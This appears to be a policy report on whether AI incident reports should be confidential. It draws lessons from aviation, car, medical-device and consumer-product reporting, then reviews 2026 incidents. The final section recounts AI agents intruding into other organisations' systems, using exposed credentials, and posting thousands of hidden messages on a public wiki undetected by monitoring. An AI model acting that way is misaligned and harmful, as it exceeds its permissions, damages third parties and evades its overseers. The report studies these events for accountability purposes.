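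Most of the arguments concern one of the model's terms. Candour raises r(confidential), while outsiders who catch missing reports raise r(public). Protection and research add to b, and harm from attackers, lost secrets and false alarm subtracts from it. A regulator that works harder under scrutiny gets a higher v from public reports than from confidential ones. Deterrence doesn't fit, because the model counts only what people learn from incidents. If publicity halved the number of incidents, the total learned might fall even though everyone would be better off.

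Some of the numbers could be estimated from evidence. Researchers can estimate r by comparing reports with an independent count. One study did this for wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft and estimated that 91% were reported to the American aviation authority. For AI, the independent count might come from audits of developers' logs and from organisations that discovered intrusions themselves. The effect of secrecy on r is harder to measure because it requires comparing similar companies under different rules, and California, New York and Illinois all withhold the reports.

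The share of b that remains after de-identification may be the easiest to test. An authority could give engineers at several companies either full or de-identified versions of old reports and see how many could find the same fault in a test system. The ratio of b to v would still depend partly on judgement. Researchers could count the organisations that fixed something after a warning and the times a regulator acted on a report, but they would have to decide how much each was worth.

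### Candour under a legal duty

The argument that confidentiality encourages candour comes mostly from voluntary systems, where companies can decline to take part. SB 53 and the AI Act make reporting compulsory, which removes one reason for companies to stay silent. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) describes incident sharing as a collective action problem in which developers hold back partly because they can't trust competitors to share their own incidents. Economic models of voluntary sharing support this, and *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) reports that firms won't keep to sharing agreements without extra incentives. If the law binds every developer and the state enforces it, an honest company has less reason to fear that reporting incidents will make it alone look careless.

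A duty to report overcomes a company's fear of publicity only if the penalty for silence is large enough. On money alone, a company will report when it expects reporting to cost less than the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million. If, for illustration, a developer puts its chance of being caught at 20%, the expected cost of silence is at most $200,000. Bad publicity could easily cost a large AI company more than that. Under the AI Act, a developer with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €300 million, so at the same 20% the expected cost of silence could reach €60 million. The argument that confidentiality encourages candid reporting is therefore stronger in California than in Europe, partly because California's penalty is so small.

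Raising the penalty is also problematic because an investigator may not be able to tell a company that hid an incident from one that never noticed it. *Duopoly insurers' incentives for data quality under a mandatory cyber data sharing regime* (2023) summarises a 2016 model by the economists Stefan Laube and Rainer Böhme in which authorities audit companies but can't make this distinction. The model suggests that it may be difficult to set sanctions at the level needed for a reporting law to benefit society. Because SB 53's reporting deadline runs from discovery, a developer might prefer not to look hard for incidents.

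An earlier paper, Laube and Böhme's *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015), found the opposite risk. It modelled companies that divide their security budgets between detecting and preventing breaches. Companies with a duty to report spent too much on detection and too little on prevention, although some ways of enforcing the duty could shift spending back towards prevention. According to *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements*, the duty made society better off only under certain conditions, including low disclosure costs and high interdependence, where one company's security strongly affects another's. Frontier AI probably meets the second condition, since jailbreaks transfer readily between models, and confidentiality helps to meet the first. But these models cover reporting to an authority and don't show that the authority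 should keep the information confidential.

Penalties are also better at getting a company to file a report than at making the report candid. Wei and Heim recount how car manufacturers facing federal investigations gave misleading and confusing answers and denied that defects existed. One later recalled vehicles for the problem that investigators had identified. A developer can likewise meet SB 53's requirement for a "short and plain statement" without mentioning that it switched off a monitoring tool. Regulators therefore still depend on a company's candour when reporting is mandatory, but mostly for the technical explanation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes low compliance even with some mandatory systems, such as those for adverse reactions to vaccines. Fear of publicity may not be the main cause there, since a doctor who reports a reaction usually has little to hide.

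### The event, the filer and the technical detail

An authority can keep secret the event, the developer that reported it, or the technical detail, and the reasons differ for each.

| What the authority withholds | Main reasons | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|
| The event: what kind of incident happened, and when | An active investigation | A prompt to check their own systems, and a way to spot missing reports |
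| The filer: which developer reported it | Candour, misleading comparisons between companies | The ability to hold that developer to account |
| The technical detail: how it happened and which safeguards failed | Trade secrets, attackers, candour | The ability to test for the same fault and fix it |

Few of the arguments for confidentiality support hiding the incident itself for long. The main exception is that there are so few frontier developers that describing an incident can reveal which one reported it. A legislature then has to decide whether keeping the developer's name secret justifies keeping the incident secret too.

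An authority could also publish only part of the technical detail of an incident, explaining which kind of safeguard failed but not its settings. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop on a related question, how much of their risk models organisations should share. Participants supported giving general insights to a wide audience and the details to trusted technical bodies. They thought a model's structure was often more useful to others than its exact numbers, which were more sensitive and applied less well elsewhere.

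*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) describes a growing consensus among experts for reporting safety information to trusted actors in industry as well as government. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) proposes mandatory reporting of high-risk incidents in India's telecommunications sector. It would protect companies that report in good faith and offer them access to anonymized findings from the whole industry.

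California's experts recommended something close to the mixed design three months before the Legislature passed SB 53. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* said that reports could be confidential to protect proprietary information, but that it could be worth letting agencies share anonymized findings with other developers that might benefit. The Legislature made the reports confidential but did not include developers among the recipients.

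Releasing de-identified reports would serve other developers well, but the supplier whose computers the model entered might not realise it was the victim. Only the developer or an official who has read the full report can tell the supplier.

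## Confidential safety reporting in aviation, cars, medical devices and consumer products

Several older industries have collected safety reports in confidence for decades, and their records show what authorities did with the warnings. The information withheld from the public differed by industry. In American aviation, officials hide who reported a hazard but publish many of the hazards. For some medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to let anyone look up the manufacturer but kept millions of reports about device failures in a database that few doctors knew existed.

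### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too soon. NASA's anniversary newsletter, *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), recounts that a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. A yearly summary like California's would probably have come too late to warn the TWA crew.

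The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975 and soon asked NASA, which can't fine pilots, to run it. The FAA recognised that its own enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* by AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The NASA-run Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 with FAA funding.

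Reporting to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is voluntary and open to anyone. In February 2026, ASRS received 8,846 reports, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots, 1,418 from general aviation pilots, 1,302 from flight attendants and 266 from air traffic controllers. Reporters describe what they saw or did, often including their own mistakes, whereas reports under the AI laws are mostly official accounts from companies.

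The FAA rewards them with limited immunity. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot meets these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
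- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of learning about it.

Because the immunity excludes accidents, it mostly encourages reports of near misses, which outsiders might never have heard about otherwise. When an airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes its findings, whatever anyone has told NASA. SB 53, by contrast, keeps an AI developer's report from the public even when somebody has died.

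Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may call the reporter to clarify a detail. NASA then removes everything that could identify the reporter and sends back the strip of the form with their name on it as proof of filing. It destroys the original, so no named report remains for a court or journalist to request.

If a report describes a hazard that needs fixing, NASA sends a de-identified alert to an organisation that can fix it. ASRS has no authority to correct anything itself. NASA uses alert bulletins for urgent hazards and "For Your Information" notices for the rest. In 2023, one alert led Los Angeles airport to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather, and another led the FAA to correct a chart that showed the wrong direction for a holding pattern. By the end of that year, NASA had issued 7,436 alerts from 2,068,784 reports, or about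 one for every 278.

The alerts go to airports, manufacturers and the FAA rather than to the public. Pilots and researchers can read selected reports, with names removed, in an online database, and NASA publishes excerpts in a monthly newsletter that usually gets more than 1.5 million reads a year. NASA's analysts choose which reports to analyze fully and add to the database. They keep only a broad classification of the others, so much of the detail in those reports is lost.

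ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023, or about 8,800 a month, up from about 400 a month when it began. That growth shows that people are willing to use the system, but NASA calls the number of crashes the reports have prevented "unknowable". The system's influence on some rules is easier to trace. NASA says ASRS had considerable input into the 1981 rule that bars crews from unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight.

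In August 2025, the FAA also proposed protecting more of the information that the industry voluntarily shares during joint work on system-wide safety problems (FAA, 2025).

### Europe's mandatory aviation reports

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) makes much aviation reporting compulsory and covers events that could have endangered an aircraft as well as those that did. Pilots, engineers, controllers and some other staff must report a significant risk within 72 hours of learning of it, usually to their employer. The employer then has 72 hours to tell the national authority or the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA.

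Governments routinely share these reports with one another. Under EASA guidance, an authority has 30 days from receipt to transfer a report to a central European repository, which every aviation safety regulator and accident investigator in the EU can search. An ordinary report could take 36 days to reach another country's regulator. If the authority sees that another country may need to act, it must forward the information as soon as possible. The repository held 953,633 reports by the end of 2014, according to *Regulation (EU) 376/2014*, a post by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance.

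An airline or manufacturer can also request information from the repository. It can get details about its own equipment, operations or field of activity, but normally receives only anonymized or aggregated information about anything else, and it may not pass on what it learns without written consent. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act gives AI developers a comparable way to learn about one another's incidents.

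The public gets much less information. Each country must publish a safety review at least once a year, with aggregated figures, trends and the action it has taken. It may also publish anonymized reports. The regulation sets stricter rules for access to the repository than the EU's ordinary access-to-documents law does, while the AI Act contains no such express exception for AI incident reports.

Staff who report get protection against punishment for honest mistakes, though not for gross negligence or deliberate violations. Authorities may not use the reports to assign blame, but victims can still sue under national law. Companies must analyse the reports and, if they find a safety risk, send the authority preliminary results within 30 days and, in principle, final results within three months. The authority must check that the remedy works. SB 53 requires none of this follow-up, so California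 could receive a candid report and never learn whether the developer fixed the fault.

### Early warnings from carmakers

In August 2000, Firestone recalled millions of tyres, many of them on Ford Explorers, because their treads could separate at high speed. American officials eventually linked the tyres to more than 270 deaths. Ford had already begun replacing similar tyres in Saudi Arabia and elsewhere, but no law required it to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator. An analyst at the insurer State Farm sent NHTSA a list of 21 tread failures in 1998, but the agency didn't open an investigation until 2000.

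Congress responded with the TREAD Act. Carmakers must now tell NHTSA about safety campaigns they run abroad, and the larger ones must send it early-warning data every quarter. The data cover deaths, injuries, property damage, warranty claims, consumer complaints and field reports, in which dealers or company staff describe faults they have seen.

NHTSA publishes early-warning data on deaths, injuries and property damage. It treats warranty claims, field reports and complaints sent to manufacturers as confidential, mainly because rivals could use them. The rule covers whole categories of data, so a carmaker doesn't have to justify secrecy case by case. Tyre makers argued that the TREAD Act exempted all early-warning data from the Freedom of Information Act, but a federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2008.

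The public can learn of a car defect later than NHTSA and the manufacturer do, because only NHTSA and the manufacturer can see warranty claims. A defective part may produce hundreds of these claims before it injures anyone. Owners can partly make up for this by complaining directly to NHTSA, which publishes their complaints without their names.

Even NHTSA doesn't get the data quickly. Quarterly reports are due 60 days after the quarter ends, so a claim that a carmaker receives on 1 January may not reach the agency until 30 May. The agency can also overlook information it already has. A Wisconsin state trooper's report from 2007 connected a faulty ignition switch in a Chevrolet Cobalt to airbags that didn't inflate. NHTSA had the report, but General Motors did not begin recalling the cars until 2014, and a compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. Outside engineers might have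 made the connection sooner if they could have searched the confidential data, though they might have missed it too.

NHTSA has been more open about automated driving. Its Standing General Order of June 2021 requires companies to report certain crashes that occur while an automated driving or driver-assistance system is in use or up to 30 seconds afterward. The agency regularly publishes the reports as spreadsheets that name the company. A company can ask it to redact three fields: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions its system was designed for, and the written account of the crash.

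These are the fields another developer would most want. In reports that NHTSA published during 2025, Tesla claimed confidentiality for its written accounts of crashes, while most of Waymo's were public. Someone studying a Tesla crash could learn roughly where it happened and what the car hit, but not what the car did beforehand.

Naming companies also made it easy to draw misleading comparisons between them. Of the first 392 crashes that NHTSA published for cars with driver-assistance systems, 273 involved Teslas. Tesla had many of these cars on the road, and they sent crash data to the company automatically, so it was likely to learn of more crashes than its rivals did. NHTSA warned readers not to compare companies using the raw counts.

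The third amendment to the order, in force since June 2025, loosened the reporting requirements. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to report a crash involving driver assistance just because the car was towed, and they can leave out minor automated-driving crashes that cause less than about $1,000 of damage. Companies can still request redactions.

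Companies don't always report candidly, even when they can keep the written account confidential. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. NHTSA could check the reports because there was video of the crash. When an AI model enters another company's computers, the developer's own logs may be the only complete record.

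### The FDA's hidden device reports

The FDA runs a public database called MAUDE, where doctors and engineers look for reports of medical devices that have failed. From 1997, under a programme called alternative summary reporting, the agency let some manufacturers with exemptions send it a periodic spreadsheet of well-known problems instead of filing a public report on each one. Manufacturers generally still had to report deaths in MAUDE.

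The FDA used spreadsheets to reduce its reviewers' workload, not to encourage candour. Larry Kessler, a former official, said in KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* that about 15 staff had to review thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical. With a spreadsheet, they could look for new problems and sudden increases. This was a sensible way to help reviewers, but it didn't require keeping the spreadsheets from everyone else.

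In 2016, MAUDE received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue. The hidden database received nearly 10,000 reports of stapler malfunctions that year, so a surgeon searching MAUDE would have found fewer than 1% of the year's reports. Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE after seeing a stapler lock during an operation and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds said they had experienced a malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

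An empty public database can be more misleading than no database, because doctors may take the lack of reports as evidence that a device is safe. Sales staff could print the public reports to reassure a surgeon. AI incident summaries could mislead in the same way if readers forget how much the summaries leave out.

The programme was obscure but not officially secret. The FDA at first published the list of exempt devices, and one of its officials mentioned the programme in a medical journal in 2004. But Robert Califf, the FDA's deputy commissioner and then commissioner between 2015 and 2017, told the reporters he had never heard of it. Device specialists at ECRI, a nonprofit that advises hospitals on device safety, hadn't heard of it either. The reporters found passing references to exemptions in public records and questioned the agency for months. The FDA estimated that one of their records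 requests would take 22 months.

They reported on 7 March 2019 that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the hidden database since 2016. On 21 June, 106 days later, the FDA posted reports covering 1999 to 2019 (date from Brennan, 2019, *FDA Releases 20 Years of Data on Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*). Manufacturers had filed some of them up to 20 years earlier. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counts 5.7 million newly public incidents, while the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) counts more than 6 million.

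FDA official Jeff Shuren said in *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that the agency had granted 108 exemptions in all and had been winding the programme down since 2017. From that year, manufacturers with exemptions also had to file a public companion report giving the total number of events for the quarter. The press therefore wasn't solely responsible for ending the programme, though it probably hastened the release of the old files. Those files took some effort to use because, according to Lenz (2019) in *FDA Updates MDR Program in an Effort to Increase Transparency*, the FDA supplied them as compressed files, one for each year, and only the most recent reports were searchable through MAUDE.

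The agency began a review of stapler safety soon after the article appeared. In October 2021 it tightened its oversight of staplers and sent doctors advice on using them safely. The agency had the reports all along, so a lack of information did not cause the delay. Public attention probably prompted the review.

The replacement programme still lets manufacturers summarise malfunctions every quarter, but the summaries appear in MAUDE, and manufacturers can't use the programme to report deaths or serious injuries. It shows that an authority can save its staff's time without hiding the events from the public.

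Summaries can still make public reports undercount injuries. Under a separate exemption for injuries alleged in lawsuits, makers of pelvic mesh could file a single public report covering as many as 1,175 injuries and list them in a spreadsheet that only the FDA received.

### Section 6(b) and an infant sleeper

Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act restricts what the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US regulator of household products, can say about a company. According to the text on GovInfo, the CPSC normally has to send a manufacturer a summary and wait at least 15 days before releasing information from which the public could identify the company. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and fair, and the company can sue to stop the release.

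The CPSC faces stricter limits on releasing what a company reports about hazards in its own products. It can release that information only if it has sued the company, accepted the company's plan to correct the problem, obtained the company's consent, or published a finding that public health and safety requires disclosure. Since 2011 the agency has run a public database of complaints from consumers and others, but under the statute, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, companies' own reports remain subject to section 6(b). The public can therefore have access to a parent's complaint about an injury without seeing the manufacturer's report of it.

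Fisher-Price's Rock 'n Play, an inclined sleeper for babies, is the best-known case of a late warning. Babies could roll over in it and suffocate. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform's staff report *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021) describes what the CPSC knew and when it told parents.

| Date | What happened | Days since Fisher-Price's report |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2018 | Fisher-Price tells the CPSC about 14 deaths; the agency's own count is 17 | 0 |
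| 31 May 2018 | The CPSC warns about inclined sleepers without naming a product | 104 |
| 1 April 2019 | The CPSC gives Fisher-Price 24 hours to comment on a warning that names the Rock 'n Play | 409 |
| 5 April 2019 | The CPSC publishes that warning | 413 |
| 12 April 2019 | Fisher-Price and the CPSC announce a recall and report more than 30 deaths | 420 |

A mistake by the CPSC helped to end the delay. Early in 2019 it sent incident data to the magazine *Consumer Reports* and forgot to remove the names of products and manufacturers. It asked the magazine to destroy the data, but the magazine refused. *Consumer Reports* found at least 29 deaths linked to the Rock 'n Play and asked the CPSC for comment on 1 April. That same day, the agency told Fisher-Price that it planned to issue a warning. Staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform found documents showing that neither the agency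 nor the company had been planning a recall before the magazine's investigation.

Peter Feldman, a CPSC commissioner, rejects the general criticism of section 6(b). He points out in *Statement of Commissioner Peter A. Feldman* (2023) that the agency can publish a warning within 24 hours if it finds that public health and safety requires it. By his count, it had issued 25 warnings without the companies' agreement in the previous two years, compared with few, if any, from 2013 to 2016. He attributes the earlier scarcity to a lack of will.

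The Rock 'n Play timeline supports parts of both accounts. The CPSC used the 24-hour procedure in April 2019, so section 6(b) did not rule out a quick warning in 2018. But the agency would have had to justify a finding, and it didn't yet think it had enough evidence. It hired a researcher to study whether babies were more likely to roll over and suffocate on an incline. Her preliminary results and further reports of deaths contributed to the April warning. Section 6(b) made staying silent easier while officials were unsure, even though parents might have wanted to know about 17 deaths before anyone had proved the cause.

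The May 2018 alert, which named no product, didn't help much. It told parents to use the restraints in inclined sleepers but gave them no particular reason to stop using the one they had at home. An AI alert that described a fault without naming the model could be more useful to other developers, who would know how to test for the fault, but it would do little to help a company find out whether it was using the faulty model.

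Naming a product doesn't always stop people from using it either. In a survey published a year after the recall, one in ten childcare centres with babies under one said they still used inclined sleepers.

Members of Congress introduced a bill to repeal section 6(b) in 2021 and again in 2023, with support from the Consumer Federation of America (2023). Companies have continued to rely on the section. *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak on the Retraction* (2024) describes how a maker of weighted sleep products for babies asked the agency to retract published safety statements.

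### Hidden names, hidden events and urgent hazards

| System | Who runs it | Name hidden from the public? | Events hidden from the public? | Urgent hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA, which can't punish pilots | Yes | Partly; selected reports are public | Screening within 5 working days, then an alert to whoever can fix the hazard |
| EU aviation reports | National authorities and EASA | Yes | Mostly; yearly summaries are public | Other authorities told "as soon as possible"; no deadline for the public |
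| Car early-warning data | NHTSA, the regulator | No | Warranty claims, field reports and complaints to the company | Quarterly data; public warnings come through recalls |
| Automated-driving crashes | NHTSA, the regulator | No | No, but companies can request redactions | Report within 5 days for serious crashes; regular publication |
| Alternative summary reporting | FDA, the regulator | No | Mostly, until 2019 | No public warning from the reports themselves |
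| Companies' product reports | CPSC, the regulator | Yes, by default | Yes, by default | 15 days' notice to the company, or 24 hours after a safety finding |

In the stapler and Rock 'n Play cases, regulators had the reports, but surgeons and parents lacked the facts they needed. Withholding only the reporter's name does less harm, because a pilot can learn from an account of a confusing taxiway without knowing who got lost there.

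Who runs a reporting system probably matters more when reporting is voluntary. Pilots could stop writing to ASRS if NASA passed their names to the FAA. Carmakers are legally required to send early-warning data, so NHTSA's power to punish them has less effect on whether it receives a report, though it may well affect what the report contains.

None of these systems automatically gives the public a quick warning. Someone has to read the reports, recognise the danger and decide to speak, and the rules affect how hard that decision is. NHTSA has more freedom to speak than the CPSC, and its former acting head David Friedman has said this freedom allowed it to call for the recall of millions of dangerous Takata airbags. CIRCIA, the American law on cyber incidents, goes further, at least in its text, by requiring officials to warn others of ongoing threats.

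### What the histories cannot prove

Flying became much safer during the years ASRS operated, but airlines also got better aircraft, training and collision-warning equipment. There is no comparable American aviation industry without confidential reporting to measure against, and the effect of ASRS is hard to separate from the effects of the other improvements because it contributed to some of them.

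Report counts are also poor evidence of risk. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet. Medtronic's public reports about surgical staples rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018, after the company stopped using its exemption. Both counts could have changed this much even if each flight or staple was as dangerous as before.

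The known cases are also unrepresentative. Journalists and congressional investigators look for secrecy that did harm, and they can find it only after something leaks. If a confidential report leads a company to repair a fault quietly, they may have nothing to write about. Other hidden hazards may have killed people without anyone linking the deaths to them.

The CPSC knew about 17 Rock 'n Play deaths in February 2018 and announced more than 30 at the recall. The difference is not a reliable estimate of how many deaths the delay caused, because some of the additional deaths may have happened before February 2018 and come to light later, and some parents might have ignored a warning. Still, for over a year the agency had information that parents lacked, and it was able to act within days once a magazine was about to publish.

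### Where AI differs

An AI developer is harder to keep anonymous than a pilot who reports to ASRS, because more than 100,000 people report to ASRS each year, while an authority might receive only three reports from two AI developers. The EU's aviation regulation defines anonymisation as removing the organisation's name and any detail from which a reader could infer it. If the AI Office applied that standard to a distinctive incident, it might have to remove almost everything in the report.

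An AI version of ASRS could instead take reports from individual engineers, who far outnumber developers. But the FAA can offer pilots protection for their licences because it controls them. AI engineers have no such licence and are more likely to fear being fired or sued by their employer, so a reporting system for AI would need to protect them against that.

ASRS also depends on other bodies to act on its alerts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that existing regulators could deal with some risks that AI incident reports reveal, perhaps without new powers specific to AI. That seems plausible for a medical chatbot, which a health regulator might already supervise. It is harder to see who could order a developer to change how it tests an unreleased model, since Cal OES lacks clear powers to.

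A detailed account of how an AI model got past its developer's monitoring could also help someone reproduce the attack, whereas NASA can publish an account of a confusing airport sign without helping anyone cause a crash. An AI authority therefore has a better reason than NASA to withhold technical details, at least until developers have had time to respond.

Copying also makes delay more harmful, because thousands of copies of a model can share a fault and may all be running while the authority considers a warning. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers can change every copy at once, which Fisher-Price could not do with the 4.7 million sleepers it had sold. If the developer has released the model's weights for anyone to download, it can't recall the downloaded copies.

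Officials may also find it harder to tell who needs a warning. A misleading chart is a hazard to any crew that uses it, but an AI agent combines tools, data and other programs as it works. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing. Researchers have not yet established whether an incident involving one agent is a useful guide to incidents involving others, and the evidence needed to find out may be deleted too soon. The AI Act requires operators of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but an attacker who gradually corrupts an agent's memory could go unnoticed for longer.

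## Who was told about the AI incidents of 2026, and when

In six incidents that became public in 2026, AI models built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google entered or misused other organisations' computer systems. Regulators did little to publicise the incidents. In the five cases where the source of the first public account is clear, it was the victim, the developer, outside researchers or the press.

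The table lists who learned of each incident and when. The developer could probably find any missing date in its own records, and a regulator may have it too.

| Event | Discovery by the developer | Notice to an authority | Developer's notice to the affected organisation | First public account | Days from start until the public knew whose model it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, 9–13 July | 20 July | European Commission, by 21 July according to its officials | 20 July | 16 July, Hugging Face, without knowing whose agent it was; 21 July, OpenAI | 12 |
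| Anthropic models in three organisations, from April | Unknown | European Commission, before the announcement of 30 July | Unknown | 30 July, Anthropic | 91–120 |
| OpenAI agents on the German site DseWiki, 11 May–2 July | Disputed: 21–22 June, or some weeks before 4 September | None established | Unknown | 4 September, outside researchers | 116 |
| OpenAI agents and RubyGems, 5–12 May | Unknown | No formal report to the EU by 18 September | None before 11 September, according to outside researchers | 12 May, RubyGems, without knowing who was responsible; 11 September, outside researchers | 129 |
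| OpenAI agent on an Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | Unknown | Australian government, 10 September | The same notice, since the government runs Medicare | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google's Gemini in three companies, May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September, the press; Google then confirmed it | 93–152 |

The last column gives a range for Anthropic and Google because the exact starting dates are unknown.

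### Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July, it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which advised users to replace their access tokens and check recent activity on their accounts. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement. Users could act on this warning even though, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face knew only that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it.

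OpenAI took longer to work out what had happened. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reconstructed events inside the company from a talk it gave in August at Black Hat, a security conference. By his account, OpenAI investigated internally and then asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and from that exchange, on 20 July, OpenAI learned that its own models were behind the attack, which had ended a week earlier. OpenAI (2026) published its first account the next day.

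Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the delay at roughly ten days from an intrusion on 11 July. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a severe critic of OpenAI, dates the start of the attack to 9 July in a timeline in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026). By his dates, OpenAI made its announcement 12 days after the attack began, and did not know that it was responsible until 11 of those days had passed.

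The delay was therefore mainly due to a failure to detect the incident. OpenAI had also missed an earlier sign. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026) reports that agents had caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems. Security staff investigated, fixed the immediate problem and let the tests resume. OpenAI later acknowledged that its researchers had not understood the wider implications of the finding.

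Other victims of the same agents waited longer to hear. On 29 July OpenAI said it was still working with outside advisers to establish how other third parties had been affected. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, has a section on additional third parties whose exposed credentials the agents had used. On 5 September, 47 days after discovering its role, OpenAI was still notifying organisations its models had affected "in less significant ways", according to the statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Those organisations could not have learned from the July headlines that they were affected.

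It is unclear what American authorities heard from OpenAI. The National (2026) asked the FBI on or before 23 July whether the company had disclosed the matter to federal authorities, and the FBI declined to comment. The White House's cyber office and OpenAI had not answered similar questions by publication. Hugging Face did make a report to law enforcement, but it could not name the developer at the time.

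Some state officials were still asking for basic facts after the public announcement. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a press release from the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, reports that 15 states called on the company to preserve its records of the incident and to protect employees who report harmful conduct. The release describes the model as one that OpenAI had "released", but a regulator with a proper incident report would have known that the more advanced of the two models was still unreleased.

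### Anthropic's three intrusions

On 30 July Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, The Indian Express reported. The earliest intrusion was in April, at least 91 days before the announcement. Anthropic had briefed the European Commission beforehand.

It is unclear when Anthropic discovered the intrusions or told the three organisations, so the cause of the delay is also unclear. The company may have noticed an intrusion in April and chosen to delay the warning while it investigated quietly until July, or it may have missed all three at the time and found them by searching old logs after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, which fits both explanations equally well, because a company that had known for months might have felt able or obliged to speak once a rival had.

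A shorter reporting deadline would have helped if Anthropic had known about the intrusions since April, but it would have done little about ones that nobody at the company had noticed.

### DseWiki

DseWiki is a little-used German site for programmers that anyone can edit. OpenAI's agents used it as a message board while working on web-search tasks. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives the main dates. The agents tested edits on another wiki on 11 May and began posting to DseWiki on 24 May. A moderator noticed on 2 June and started cleaning up. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. They stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

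The moderator therefore knew that something was wrong 94 days before the public did. Some of the agents used usernames like "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone could have chosen those. If OpenAI had called, the moderator would have known who was responsible and whom to ask to stop it.

Four outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, found the messages in August and published their analysis on 4 September. They counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color. Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* notes that the researchers relied only on what the agents had written on the wiki. They had not shown OpenAI the report in advance, and the company told Reuters it had not yet reviewed it. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day.

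The date OpenAI found out is disputed. The researchers infer that it was in June, because visitors from internet addresses associated with OpenAI came to the site on 21 and 22 June, just before the edits stopped. According to Engadget, Reuters reported that the company learned of the incident only weeks before the researchers published. The Next Web claims that none of the monitoring in place caught the agents' activity.

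The June date seems more likely, because the activity ended the day after the first visit. The training tasks could have finished then by coincidence, but it is simpler to suppose that somebody at OpenAI saw the wiki and stopped the agents. The two dates could both be right, since an engineer might have shut down the activity in June without executives hearing about it until August.

Going by the June date, OpenAI failed to detect the activity for 41 days and then stayed silent for another 75. OpenAI said it stayed silent because it had handled the wiki as misalignment, meaning model behaviour its developers did not intend, rather than as a security incident. The company usually reports misalignment in research publications, such as the documents that accompany a new model. In the Hugging Face case, it had followed its security procedures, contacting the victim immediately and announcing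 the incident publicly the next day.

This internal classification worked much like a legal threshold. Once OpenAI had classified the wiki incident as research, its ordinary practice did not require anyone to tell the site's owner. The company said it had considered the incident similar to others it had already described in public. Those general descriptions might have satisfied a researcher, but they were of no use to a moderator deleting thousands of pages. OpenAI has since conceded that its disclosure practices need to expand and promised a framework for reporting misalignment.

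OpenAI may also have had a less innocent reason for keeping quiet about the wiki. According to Reuters, executives did so because of the fallout from the Hugging Face attack, and some employees who wanted to investigate met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation. Mowshowitz notes that the company left the wiki out of its 26 August technical report and its 31 August reply to a congressional letter, although he thinks one of the letter's questions clearly covered it. He calls this a cover-up. If he is right about the question, the omission from the reply is harder to defend than the omission from the technical report, which was about a different incident.

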